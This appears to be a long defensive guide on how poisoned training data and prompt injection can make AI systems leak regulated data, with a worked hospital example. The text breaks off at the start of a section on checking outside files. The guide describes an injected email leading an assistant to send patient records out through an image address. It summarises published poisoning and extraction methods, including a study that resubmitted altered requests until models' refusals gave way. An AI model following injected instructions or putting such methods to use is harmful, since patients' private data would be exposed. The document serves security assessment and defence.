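# How poisoned training files and crafted prompts can leak regulated data from AI systems, and how to prevent it

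## Regulated data in an AI system and the ways it can leave

Regulated data is information covered by a law or binding standard on how it may be handled and disclosed. It includes health records and other personal data, payment card numbers, and some unclassified government information. Organisations bring this data into AI systems by training a model on it or by giving a running model permission to read it. In either case, someone with no right to the data may be able to move it out of the system, which is called exfiltration.

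An attacker can make an AI system leak regulated data in two main ways, data poisoning and prompt injection. Data poisoning means planting records in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Prompt injection means giving a model text that it follows as an instruction, even though the writer had no authority to instruct it. A model can also leak data without an attacker, by repeating part of its training data to someone who asked an innocent question.

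Anyone who has to protect such a system, or judge whether someone else has, first needs to know what data is in it and where. This can be hard to work out, because one patient's message can end up in five places, and only a couple of them look like a database.

### The legal classes

Four classes will do for most purposes.

- US health information. Under eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, the government's online text of the federal health privacy rules, protected health information is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that a provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received, and that identifies the person or reasonably could. A company that stores or processes it on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" under the same rules, and most AI vendors serving hospitals would seem to fit that description.
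- EU personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to take information outside the law for an organisation that could identify the person only with disproportionate effort, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules* explained, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states would go into negotiations defending the existing definition.
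- Payment card data. PCI SSC, the card industry's standards council, defines cardholder data as at minimum the full card number, with or without the name, expiry date and service code. Sensitive authentication data, such as the printed security code, may pass through a system during a payment but should not stay there, which matters to anyone who keeps chat transcripts.
- Controlled unclassified information. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines this as information that the US government, or somebody acting for it, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control. Classified information is a separate category with its own rules.

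The US health rules cover information in any "form or medium", so a copy in a search index or a chat log is still protected health information. Even the "provision of access to" such information outside the entity that holds it counts as a disclosure. It is harder to argue that a model's weights contain protected health information, because nobody can point to where a given record sits in them. But if a user can extract the record, the practical result is the same.

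### How a language model comes to hold data

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts the next fragment of text (a token) well. In pretraining, a developer trains the model on an enormous general collection of text, much of it scraped from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which is more text than anyone reads before training on it.

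In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Each example in the dataset is a training record, and a single training file may hold thousands. Models memorise some records, which means they store them closely enough to reproduce them. Recovering those records by querying the model is called extraction.

Once training ends, the model's weights stop changing. Everything else it works with arrives as text in its context window, the text it can read while writing an answer. The window holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, the conversation so far and anything the surrounding software adds. With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval store, for passages related to the question and adds them to the window. With memory, the software saves notes from one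 conversation and adds them to the window in later ones.

An agent is a model that can act through tools. The model writes a request, such as to search a mailbox or send a message. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. A hijacked agent can therefore misuse its tools, in addition to producing bad text as a hijacked chatbot can.

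The model receives all of this material as a single sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language model applications to this lack of separation between data and instructions, because an attacker who can get text into the data can try to give the model instructions. They compare the problem to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers have trained models to rank instructions by source and have built filters to catch suspicious text, but Vassilev and colleagues conclude that none of these measures stops every attack technique.

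### Five places where the data sits

- Model weights. These hold whatever the model memorised, with no index and no list of contents. Deleting one person's record from them is difficult. Exact removal means retraining from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint, and the cheaper approximate methods give weaker guarantees.
- Training files. These are ordinary files with complete, verbatim records in them. A team that has finished fine-tuning tends to forget about them, and copies may remain with labelling contractors or in cloud storage.
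- The retrieval store. This holds the documents themselves plus an index, usually of numerical representations called embeddings that let the software search by meaning. Its contents are exact and current, which makes it the richest target in most systems that have one.
- Context and memory. The context window holds regulated data only while the model is working on an answer. Memory keeps some of it for weeks or longer, often in a form that no one reviews.
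- Logs. Many operators record prompts, retrieved passages, replies and tool calls in order to fix faults. The log then contains a second copy of everything regulated that passed through the context window, frequently under looser access rules than the original.

Text taken from a retrieval store is accurate, while text recovered from a model's weights comes in fragments. Vassilev and colleagues note that a model may also attach personal information to the wrong person. Such an error can still harm the person named, and it makes a leak from weights harder to confirm.

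### The two routes in the standard lists

Auditors and suppliers will probably name these attacks using one of two reference lists. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and controls. It classifies taking regulated data as a "privacy compromise" (NISTAML.03). The attacker's means can include controlling some training data, controlling resources the model reads at runtime, submitting queries, and controlling the model itself.

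The other list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks. OWASP (2026) revised it this summer, drawing for the first time on thousands of recorded incidents as well as expert opinion. OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for agents. The ranks below come from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The two lists are paired by subject, more roughly than in OWASP's own mapping.

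| What happens | NIST category | OWASP 2026 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Planted training records give the model hidden behaviour | Backdoor poisoning (.023), training data attacks (.037) | Data and model poisoning (5th), supply chain risks (4th) |
| A user types text that overrides the operator's instructions | Prompt injection (.018) | Prompt injection (1st) |
| A document, message or web page carries the instructions | Indirect prompt injection (.015), compromising connected resources (.039) | Prompt injection (1st), excessive agency (3rd), vector and embedding weaknesses (9th) |
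| A user draws out training records or other private text | Data extraction (.038) | Sensitive information disclosure (2nd) |
| A user draws out the system prompt | Prompt extraction (.035) | Hidden context exposure (8th) |

The index of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists plain "data poisoning" (.013) under attacks on availability and integrity. Under privacy, it lists backdoor poisoning, which trains a behaviour into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A reader who looks up only "data poisoning" could easily conclude, wrongly, that poisoning has no bearing on confidentiality. Since June 2025, the publication page has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so it is safer to cite a category by name as well as by number.

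According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made OWASP's top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but injection may also be rarer than practitioners fear, or victims may fail to notice it. For sensitive information disclosure, the expert vote and the incident record agree closely. That category includes attacks but also many accidents, such as staff pasting personal data into a model that later shows it to other users.

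Many writers use "poisoning" for malicious documents in a retrieval store as well as for malicious training data, which causes confusion. A single document in the store can be enough to steer a model's answers, but it works as indirect prompt injection and does not change the model's weights. Removing it ends the problem unless the system has already copied its text elsewhere. A model trained on poisoned records, however, keeps the behaviour it learned from them even after someone deletes the file.

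An injected prompt can write itself into memory or a retrieval store and act again in later sessions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 studies and incidents, describes such attacks and divides them into seven stages, from entry through persistence to the final theft or damage. The count of attacks that passed through four or more stages is at least 21 in the abstract but fifteen in the introduction. An inventory that treats each conversation separately would omit the persistent attacks.

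### Drawing the map of paths

Before choosing any control, the person responsible should map the paths by which data could leave the system, using three lists and a join that links them.

The first step is to list the five places and record what class of regulated data each holds, roughly how much, and whose permissions the system uses to read it. Permissions matter because an assistant that searches every record with its own broad account can show a receptionist what only a consultant should see.

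The next group to list is the writers, meaning everyone who can put text into what the system learns from or reads. Anyone in the world can write to an assistant that reads incoming mail by sending it an email. Outsiders can also write to a system through web forms, support tickets, shared calendars and any public page it may open. Teams tend to miss these people and list only the employees with editing rights. On the training side, the writers include labelling contractors, the supplier of the base model and the publishers of outside datasets. Vassilev and colleagues note that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy one of the domains and change what the address delivers.

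The third list covers exits, which are the ways the system's output can reach the outside. Replies, messages and calls to other services are the obvious ones. Links and images are less obvious exits, and they can leak data because a web address can contain text. If a link's address includes a patient's diagnosis, clicking the link sends the diagnosis to the owner of the destination site. An image can leak the diagnosis without a click, because the software displaying the reply automatically requests the image and sends its full address with the request. The list should record who can receive output through each exit and whether a person must act first.

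Combining the lists of stores, writers and exits shows the paths by which data can leak. A path exists wherever a writer's text can be in the model's context at the same time as data from a store, while an exit is open. Training paths need a slightly different check, because the writer may have acted months earlier and the data comes out to whoever queries the model. That check covers whose text went into training alongside the regulated records, and who can now use the resulting model.

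A company that handles payment cards may already have half of this. The PCI SSC glossary defines a data-flow diagram as one that shows how data moves through an organisation's systems and to and from external parties. Such a diagram normally doesn't list who can send text to the system, because in conventional software sending text doesn't in itself let a person give the system commands.

### A quick test, and what it leaves out

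*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker first check than joining the lists. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argues that three capabilities are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If a system has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the model fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this particular attack.

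Many demonstrations support this. Willison lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others, including EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one case, a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub supplied all three capabilities: it could read public issues, which any stranger can file, read private code, and publish changes where that stranger could see them. The vendors fixed almost all of the cases promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, which suggests that this is the easiest fix. In most of these products, the model itself therefore remained as easy to manipulate as before.

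Failing the test is a very good reason to reject a design, but passing it is weaker evidence of safety because the test does not cover leakage from the model's weights to an ordinary user. For example, a chat service with no web access, documents or tools might run on a model fine-tuned on private correspondence. The service has no untrusted content in Willison's sense and cannot contact anyone. Yet when a user types the opening words of a message, the model can complete it with another person's telephone number. Vassilev and colleagues report that such completions have yielded email addresses, phone numbers and locations. Extraction tends to work better on larger models, and better still when the user already knows part of the record.

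It seems more useful to keep the three conditions narrow and ask separately whether regulated data went into training and who can query the model now. If the user's question counted as untrusted content and the reply as an outside communication, every chatbot with private data would fail the test, and it would no longer help anyone choose between designs. A similar question applies to retrieval. Users can sometimes ask directly for database rows or document text that the model was only meant to summarise, and receive them. This can happen without an outsider or a hidden instruction if the software does not check each user's own rights before it fetches a passage.

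### The map for a hospital group

A hypothetical hospital group, for example, keeps 200,000 patient records of about 2 KB each in a retrieval store, or roughly 400 MB of text. It bought a model from an outside supplier and fine-tuned it on 5,000 message threads between patients and staff. Staff use an assistant built on that model. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches the patient records, displays web images in its replies and can send mail.

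| Store | Regulated data in it | Who can write to it | Where the data can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | 200,000 records, about 400 MB | Staff, outside clinics, patients who fill in forms | Into the context window, then through any exit |
| Training file | 5,000 message threads | The patients and staff who wrote the messages | Into the weights; to anyone who can open the file |
| Model weights | Whatever the model memorised from the threads | The same people, plus the supplier of the base model | Into replies and outgoing mail |
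| Context and memory | Current mail, fetched records, saved notes | Anyone who can send the hospital an email | Through replies, images and outgoing mail |
| Logs | Copies of everything above that passed through the assistant | Everyone above, indirectly | To whoever can read the logs |

The assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions, which makes the worst path possible. A stranger sends an email containing instructions for the assistant. When a staff member asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the stranger's text enters the context window. The assistant searches the patient records as instructed and writes a reply containing an image whose address includes text from a record. The staff member's device then requests the image, which sends the address and the record text in it to the stranger's server. The staff member has done nothing unusual and may see only a small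 broken image.

Turning off web images blocks that route, but the assistant can still send data out by email. Email is somewhat easier to police, because each sent message leaves a copy and the hospital could require a person to approve each one. Neither route can move 400 MB at once, because the assistant can send only what it has first fetched into its context window.

If the hospital then stops the assistant from reading incoming mail, strangers can still get text to it through patient records. A referral letter from an outside clinic or a free-text answer on an intake form becomes part of a record, which stays in the retrieval store until a search returns it. On the map, those 200,000 records are therefore untrusted content as well as data to protect. A team would probably be more likely to leave them out of its first list of writers than any other entry.

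The logs hold whatever the assistant has fetched or written, so anyone who can read them belongs on the map of where regulated data goes, even if they never use the assistant. If an outside company runs the logging service, regulated data has already left the organization, perhaps lawfully under a business associate agreement. If an engineer later uses the logs for fine-tuning, a stranger's email message that the assistant fetched can end up in a training file.

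There are only one fortieth as many threads (5,000) as records, but the usual fixes do not protect the threads once they are in the model's weights. Even with mail, images and retrieval all switched off, a nurse could ask a routine question and receive a sentence from another patient's thread. Because the nurse works for the hospital, that would not be a disclosure under the US rules, though it might well be an improper use. If the assistant mails the same sentence to a patient, or the hospital later offers the same model to patients as a chat service, the data has gone outside the organization and the hospital may have to notify people of a breach.

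The last path starts in the training file. Patients wrote part of those 5,000 threads, so someone who knew or guessed that the hospital would train on its messages could have posed as a patient and written some of them. One planted thread would make up 0.02% of the file, and ten would make up 0.2%. It would take an experiment to find out whether such a small share could make the model leak what other patients wrote.

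## Judging whether poisoned training records can make a model reveal other people's data

Judging by published experiments, ten planted threads among the hospital's 5,000 would probably be too few to make its model reveal other patients' messages. Fifty might be enough if the attacker could write both sides of each conversation. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) planted 50 records among 5,040 genuine ones, fine-tuned a model on the mixture and recovered 8.84% of the genuine questions almost word for word. Without the planted records, they recovered 2.38%.

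Anyone judging a system needs both numbers, because the 2.38% leaks even when no attacker has planted anything, and a control that deals only with poisoning won't stop that leak.

### What models reveal without poisoning

Extraction depends on the size of the model, what the user already knows, and how often a record recurs in the training data, since a model is more likely to memorise a repeated record. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured all three effects. A patient's thread usually appears only once in a training file, which gives it some protection. But fine-tuning normally passes through the file several times, and somebody asking about a neighbour or a former husband may already know much of what the thread contains.

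The largest recent extractions were of books. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue word for word. Counting only long stretches that nearly matched the original, they extracted 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers resubmitted altered versions of the request until one worked, which took 258 tries for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

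Newer models have since replaced all four. A famous book is also an extreme case, because the web presumably holds many copies and quotations of it, and most of the experiments on eleven in-copyright books yielded 10% or less. The Harry Potter figure is therefore a poor forecast for patient messages. It is better evidence about refusals. Claude's refusal hid the text but left it in the weights, although GPT-4.1's refusal to go past the first chapter did keep the leak small.

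A model can also produce a matching text that it never memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tested Llama 2 13B with a procedure that had earlier extracted a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from a model. The procedure worked on the Gretzky line, but it worked equally well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. An auditor can guard against this by holding some genuine records out of training and running the same queries on them. If the model produces the held-out records as often as the others, the queries are supplying the answer or the text is easy to guess. Random numbers leave much less doubt, since the chance of guessing a nine-digit number is one in a billion.

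For the hospital, Furukawa and Oprea's results on ordinary fine-tuning are probably a better guide than the books. They tested four open models of 7 to 14 billion weights on two sets of mathematics and programming questions. Before fine-tuning, the models could reproduce at most 0.51% of the questions nearly verbatim. After fine-tuning on clean data, they reproduced between 1.19% and 2.38%. At those rates, somebody could recover about 60 to 120 of the hospital's 5,000 threads without planting any records. The hospital's rates may well differ. Mathematics questions follow common patterns, which makes them easier to reconstruct, but a patient's story has more unusual detail for a model to memorize.

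### Making a stranger's record stand out

It is less obvious how a planted record could raise the leakage of another record, one that the attacker has never seen. The explanation starts with the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For a secret s that follows some known text x, it is

L(s | x) = −log P(s | x)

where P(s | x) is the probability that the model writes s after x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the secret's individual tokens, so the loss is a sum over tokens. With natural logarithms, a secret with a probability of 0.003 has a loss of about 5.8, and a secret with a probability of 0.44 has a loss of about 0.8.

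Planting copies of a secret would lower the model's loss on it, but the attacker would already need to know the secret, and so would learn nothing. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) instead looked for a way to increase a record's influence, meaning how much its presence changes the trained model. Outliers have the most influence, because a model that has not trained on an outlier predicts it badly. The attacker can't edit the victim's record, but can plant other records that make it look like an outlier.

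The researchers first tried this on models that classify photographs. They planted copies of a target photograph under a wrong label, so that the correctly labelled original, if it was in the training data, became an exception to what the model had learned. With eight wrong copies, they correctly identified 59% of the photographs that had been in the training data, up from 7%, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of those that had not. This kind of attack, called membership inference, reveals only that a record was present, but even that can be harmful, since taking part in a medical trial may reveal a diagnosis. The gain was largest for the photographs that had been safest before, so being ordinary no longer protects a record. Among the 5% that were hardest to identify, four wrong copies raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43%.

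Tramèr and colleagues then tested text models. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens from Wikipedia and added canaries, which are fake, unique records planted to reveal a leak. Each canary was a 125-token passage followed by a secret, a random six-digit number. They had the trained model score all one million possible numbers after the passage and tried the best-scoring ones first. The median secret took 9,018 guesses without poisoning and 230 when the training data also included 64 poisoned passages with filler in place of the secret.

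To get down to 230, the attacker also had to choose the passage that came before the secret. Someone who designs an intake form or sends a message that the victim answers might be able to do that, but most attackers would not. When the attacker knew the passage but hadn't chosen it, 64 insertions cut the average number of guesses by a factor of about three and a half. Poisoning started to help once the attacker knew about the last eight tokens before the secret, or roughly six words. The attacker also needs to see the model's scores, and Furukawa and Oprea point out that commercial models often return only text.

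Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) removed some of these conditions in *Teach LLMs to Phish*. They planted tens of harmless-looking sentences, knowing only roughly what the private records would look like, and recovered secrets such as card numbers in more than 10% of attempts, sometimes 50%. An attacker who expected short biographies of users, for instance, could plant biographies of public figures such as Alexander Hamilton. In the main set-up, they put these sentences in the pretraining data, and the secret came later, in the fine-tuning data, where it might appear only once.

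The hospital could not detect this attack by inspecting its fine-tuning file. The planted text went into the base model before the hospital bought it, so the model could be primed to memorise the hospital's 5,000 threads even if all of them were genuine.

### Surrounding a secret with decoys

In June 2026, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, gave the idea of an artificial outlier a more exact form. Their attacker plants decoys, which are records in the victim's format with random values where the secret would be. In the most powerful version, the attacker also changes what the training minimises, to

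total = (sum of L over genuine records) − α × (sum of L over decoys)

where α is a positive number that sets how heavily the decoys count. The first term falls as the model gets better at predicting genuine records, including the one with the secret. Because of the minus sign, the total also falls as the model gets worse at predicting the decoys.

Suppose one genuine record gives Alice's Social Security number. A model can normally do fairly well on that record without learning the number, by learning that nine digits come next and spreading its probability over all the possibilities. The decoys undermine this solution because each puts a random nine-digit number in the same place, and training penalises the model for finding that number likely. Training still rewards the model for finding the true number likely. The model can satisfy both terms by making the true number likely and its rivals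 unlikely, which amounts to memorising it. The loss is then low for the true number and high for the alternatives.

Al Mamun and colleagues formally define the decoys as values that differ from the secret in a limited number of digits. An attacker who didn't know the secret could hardly choose such values on purpose, and in the paper's example the decoys carry random numbers. A hundred random numbers out of a billion are too sparse to surround any one value closely, so the effect presumably depends on the model generalising from the decoys to other numbers in the same position.

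This version worked almost every time. In GPT-2 Small, the probability of one fake Social Security number rose from 0.07 to 0.92, and in each of nine models at least 99 of 100 fake secrets ended with a probability above 0.5. But the attacker must be able to rewrite the training objective, as an employee of the firm that runs the training might. An outsider who only contributes records can't give them a negative sign in that objective.

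The researchers built a data-only variant for that outsider. They added a short machine-generated string to each decoy, using a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's to choose the string. With the string added, ordinary training on the decoy pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as the minus sign would have. With 100 such decoys, the probability of one fake Social Security number in GPT-2 Small rose from 0.003 to 0.44 over 20 passes through the data.

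The attack's success depended heavily on the number of decoys. Fifty brought the probability only to 0.09, and the attack was weaker with 500 or 1,000 than with 100. Al Mamun and colleagues attribute this to the ratio between the secret's loss and the average loss of its neighbours, which was between about 0.01 and 0.06 in most successful runs. They argue that too many decoys raise the neighbours' loss so much that the ratio leaves that range. An attacker who cannot watch the victim's training run would have to guess in advance how many decoys to use.

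The paper's tables give results for 100 fake secrets at once. The figures below show the share of secrets to which the model gave a probability above 0.5, meaning a single sampled answer would more likely than not contain the secret. The last column is for federated training, in which the attacker has more control.

| Model | No poisoning | Planted data only | One malicious participant in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
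| GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) | 0% | 57% | 93% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 76% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 98% | 97% |

The paper's introduction gives the data-only result for language models as up to 86%, but that figure matches no row of the paper's table. Across all nine models, the results in the table range from 54% to 100%, or from 92% to 100% with a looser threshold (a probability above 0.1). The Llama models leaked the most after poisoning, even though they had shown no leakage before it. They also had different training data from the GPT-2 models and a lighter form of fine-tuning, so the table doesn't establish that larger models are easier to attack this way.

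To reach these rates with 100 decoys for each of 100 secrets, the attacker would have planted about 10,000 records, and the Llama models had only about 51,000 ordinary ones. Stealing one person's number would take far fewer planted records, but stealing everyone's would be hard to hide. The operator would not have noticed anything wrong with the finished models, because their average score on six standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

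Al Mamun and colleagues also attacked models that read images, using made-up medical forms containing a patient's Social Security, card or telephone number. This test is the closest to hospital paperwork. The attacker had the form with the number missing and asked the model to fill it in, roughly as someone with a partly blacked-out copy could. With planted data alone, between 83% and 90% of the secrets ended above a probability of 0.5. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model, stopped the models from writing out the secrets but did not remove every trace of them.

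### Training shared between organisations

Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records sometimes consider federated learning instead. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends the improved model back. The patient records stay at each hospital, but the weight changes may still carry information from them.

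In Al Mamun and colleagues' test, ten participants each held 10,000 training samples and took part in 80 rounds. One was malicious and trained only on decoys for 100 secrets that the others held. Every average also included the nine honest participants' contributions, which diluted the attacker's. After training, between 83% and 100% of the secrets had a probability above 0.5 in the shared model, depending on which of nine models was trained. In the same set-up without an attacker, between 0% and 7% did.

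A malicious participant controls its own training and can use the minus sign directly, so these rates are not evidence about someone who only contributes records. They do undercut the usual selling point of federated learning, because the honest hospitals in this set-up never handed over a record, yet anyone with access to the shared model could still recover their patients' numbers. One malicious member in ten was enough to cause this leak, so a hospital invited into such a scheme should ask who the other members are.

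### Harvesting records without choosing a victim

The decoy attack suits someone who wants a particular person's number and knows what the record looks like. Furukawa and Oprea considered an attacker who knows only the general subject of the training data and will accept any data the model reveals. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a model on conversations contributed by many users.

The attacker contributes ordinary questions with sensible answers. For each one, the attacker also contributes a second exchange, in which a user asks for a question on a certain topic and the assistant replies with the original question. From a few dozen of these exchanges, the model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including questions that other people contributed. Once the model is deployed, the attacker asks for questions on some 400 topics, many times each, and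 saves the replies.

The main experiments added 100 planted records to 5,040 benign ones, and further runs used 50 or 200. The figures below are the percentage of other people's questions that the researchers recovered nearly verbatim.

| Model and dataset | None planted | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, OpenMathInstruct | 2.38 | 8.84 | 8.44 | 11.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, AceReason | 1.21 | 5.97 | 5.53 | 6.69 |
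| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 1.90 | 5.85 | 6.07 | 6.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 2.31 | 2.79 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 1.19 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.47 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, planting 50 records raised the number of recovered questions from about 120 to about 445. Planting 100 brought no further gain. In the last row, poisoning made almost no difference, and leakage was slightly lower with 50 planted records than with none. The researchers also tested Finance Alpaca, a dataset of general and financial questions. With 100 planted records, near-verbatim extraction rose for the Llama and Mistral models but fell for both Qwen models. Poisoning increased leakage in most of the combinations they tested, but an attacker could not be sure it would work on a given model.

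"Nearly verbatim" meant a similarity score above 0.80 for OpenMathInstruct, where 1 is a perfect copy, and above 0.75 for AceReason. In one example from Furukawa and Oprea, a programming exercise came back with most of its wording intact, but a search for "havana" had become a search for "haiti". Such a change hardly matters in a programming exercise, but the name or dose in a health record may be the only part that matters legally.

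The attacker also ends up with tens of thousands of generated questions and no list of the real ones. Furukawa and Oprea could count their successes because they had the training data for comparison. An attacker without that data would have to guess which questions were real, although guessing might be good enough for some purposes, such as finding a few embarrassing stories to use for blackmail.

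How much data leaks depends heavily on who writes the planted records. In the results above, the attacker wrote both the request and the reply. With 100 planted records, near-verbatim extraction for Qwen2.5-14B was 8.44% in that setting, but 3.49% when the attacker could only chat with a hosted model and the company then trained on the chats. Someone posing as a patient is in an even weaker position. They could message the hospital asking for an example of a real patient's question, but a nurse would be very unlikely to reply with one, and without that reply the training file would lack the exchange that teaches the model to reveal such questions. A labelling contractor or dataset supplier could write both sides of the exchange.

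Leakage can also depend on which parts of each thread the hospital trains the model to predict. In the main experiments, the model learned to predict both the user's question and the assistant's answer. When Furukawa and Oprea had it learn only the answers, near-verbatim extraction of questions from the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B fell from 6.48% to 1.70% on OpenMathInstruct. Without poisoning, the rate was 1.19%. A hospital that wants a model to write like its staff has little reason to train it on the patients' messages, and leaving them out of the loss requires nothing extra. This would protect the staff's replies much less, and those often repeat the diagnosis.

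### Whether a single poisoned file is enough

People who warn about this kind of attack often mention "a single poisoned file", which is accurate if the file is a dataset with dozens or hundreds of records but misleading if it suggests one document, message or uploaded form.

The best-known figure in this area, 250 documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on up to 260 billion tokens, including 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and would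 fit in one file of a few megabytes.

None of those backdoors leaked anybody's data. In the main experiment, the model produced gibberish in response to the trigger phrase. In others, it switched from English to German or complied with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. In each case, all the planted documents trained the model to follow a single rule. Making a model reveal records that the attacker has never seen is a different task, and there is no reason to expect it to take the same number of planted documents.

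| Study | Planted | Effect on other people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 64 passages for a secret | Median guesses for a six-digit number fell from 9,018 to 230 |
| Panda and colleagues | Tens of sentences | Secrets recovered in upwards of 10% of attempts, at times 50% |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | 100 decoys for a secret | Probability of one secret rose from 0.003 to 0.44 |
| Furukawa and Oprea | 50 records in all | Near-verbatim recovery rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in the best case |
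| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents in all | None; the backdoors did other things |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that leaking other people's data takes between 50 and 100 planted records, and the decoy attack needs that many for each secret. Tramèr and colleagues came closest to succeeding with one record in their work on photographs, where a single mislabeled copy made membership inference 1.75 times as successful. That attack revealed only that a photograph had been in the training data. One planted record is rarely enough, and none of these studies shows one causing a model to reveal a stranger's text.

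Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted documents matters far more than their share of the data, which is more useful for a defender to know. This held in fine-tuning too, where increasing the clean examples for Llama-3.1-8B from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. Furukawa and Oprea found something similar for leaks. When they kept 100 planted records and increased the training set from 2,500 examples to 10,000, near-verbatim extraction from Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 6.48% and 7.51%. Adding more genuine data does not seem to reduce the poison's effect. If a supplier guarantees that 99.9% of a file of 100,000 records is clean, 100 could still be bad, which is as many as any attacker in the table above needed to extract a first secret.

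### Carrying the results over to a real system

These experiments used either fake numbers as secrets or mathematics and programming questions from public datasets as "private" data. No one has published a test on real patient messages. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, and it is hard to say whether they are too high or too low.

The largest model in any of the poisoning experiments that extracted data had 14 billion weights. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the leading commercial models, which are probably much larger and which outsiders can't retrain from scratch to test. This matters less for the hospital, because an organisation that fine-tunes its own model on 5,000 threads may well choose one of about this size.

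The number of training passes raises a more serious doubt about the decoy attack. Al Mamun and colleagues trained for 20 passes, exposing the model to each secret 20 times. Furukawa and Oprea stopped after three, when their models did best on data held out of training. A team that stops at a similar point would probably see a weaker decoy attack than the published one, but there is no published figure for how much weaker. Anyone assessing a supplier can ask how many passes it made, and 20 would be a concern for other reasons too.

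The decoy attacker also has to know the format of the victim's record and the text that comes before the secret. This requirement gives little protection to card numbers, insurance forms and other records with fixed fields, because anyone can obtain a blank form. Free-text messages are harder to imitate, because an attacker can guess that a patient's thread mentions a date of birth but not the words around it. If someone trained a model on the hospital's 200,000 structured records, those records would therefore be a more attractive target than its 5,000 threads.

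The person most likely to poison the hospital's model is someone who supplies finished training examples or the base model itself. A stranger posing as a patient would need to get at least 50 messages into the training file, and in the decoy attack each message would contain a machine-generated string that a nurse might well find odd. The stranger could still succeed, particularly if an automated system answers the messages and nobody reads them before training.

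Every leak by poisoning described here took place in an experiment that researchers ran on their own models. Al Mamun and colleagues, Furukawa and Oprea, and Tramèr and colleagues do not describe anyone using planted training records to steal regulated data from a real organisation. That is only weak evidence that it has not happened, since their papers are technical studies, not surveys of incidents. A victim would also have trouble recognising such an attack, because the model would repeat a patient's details, as models sometimes do without any poisoning, and the cause would be a few dozen unremarkable records added to a file months before.

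## Checking dataset files and base models that come from outside

A dataset file can do harm before anyone trains a model on it. The software that opens the file may follow instructions inside it to read other files on the same machine or run an attacker's code. A downloaded base model can leak private data after its new owner fine-tunes it, if the publisher trained it to repeat fine-tuning data. Screening the training records for poison would not catch either problem.

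### How opening a file can run code

The files that hold datasets and models often contain more than tables of values and lists of numbers.

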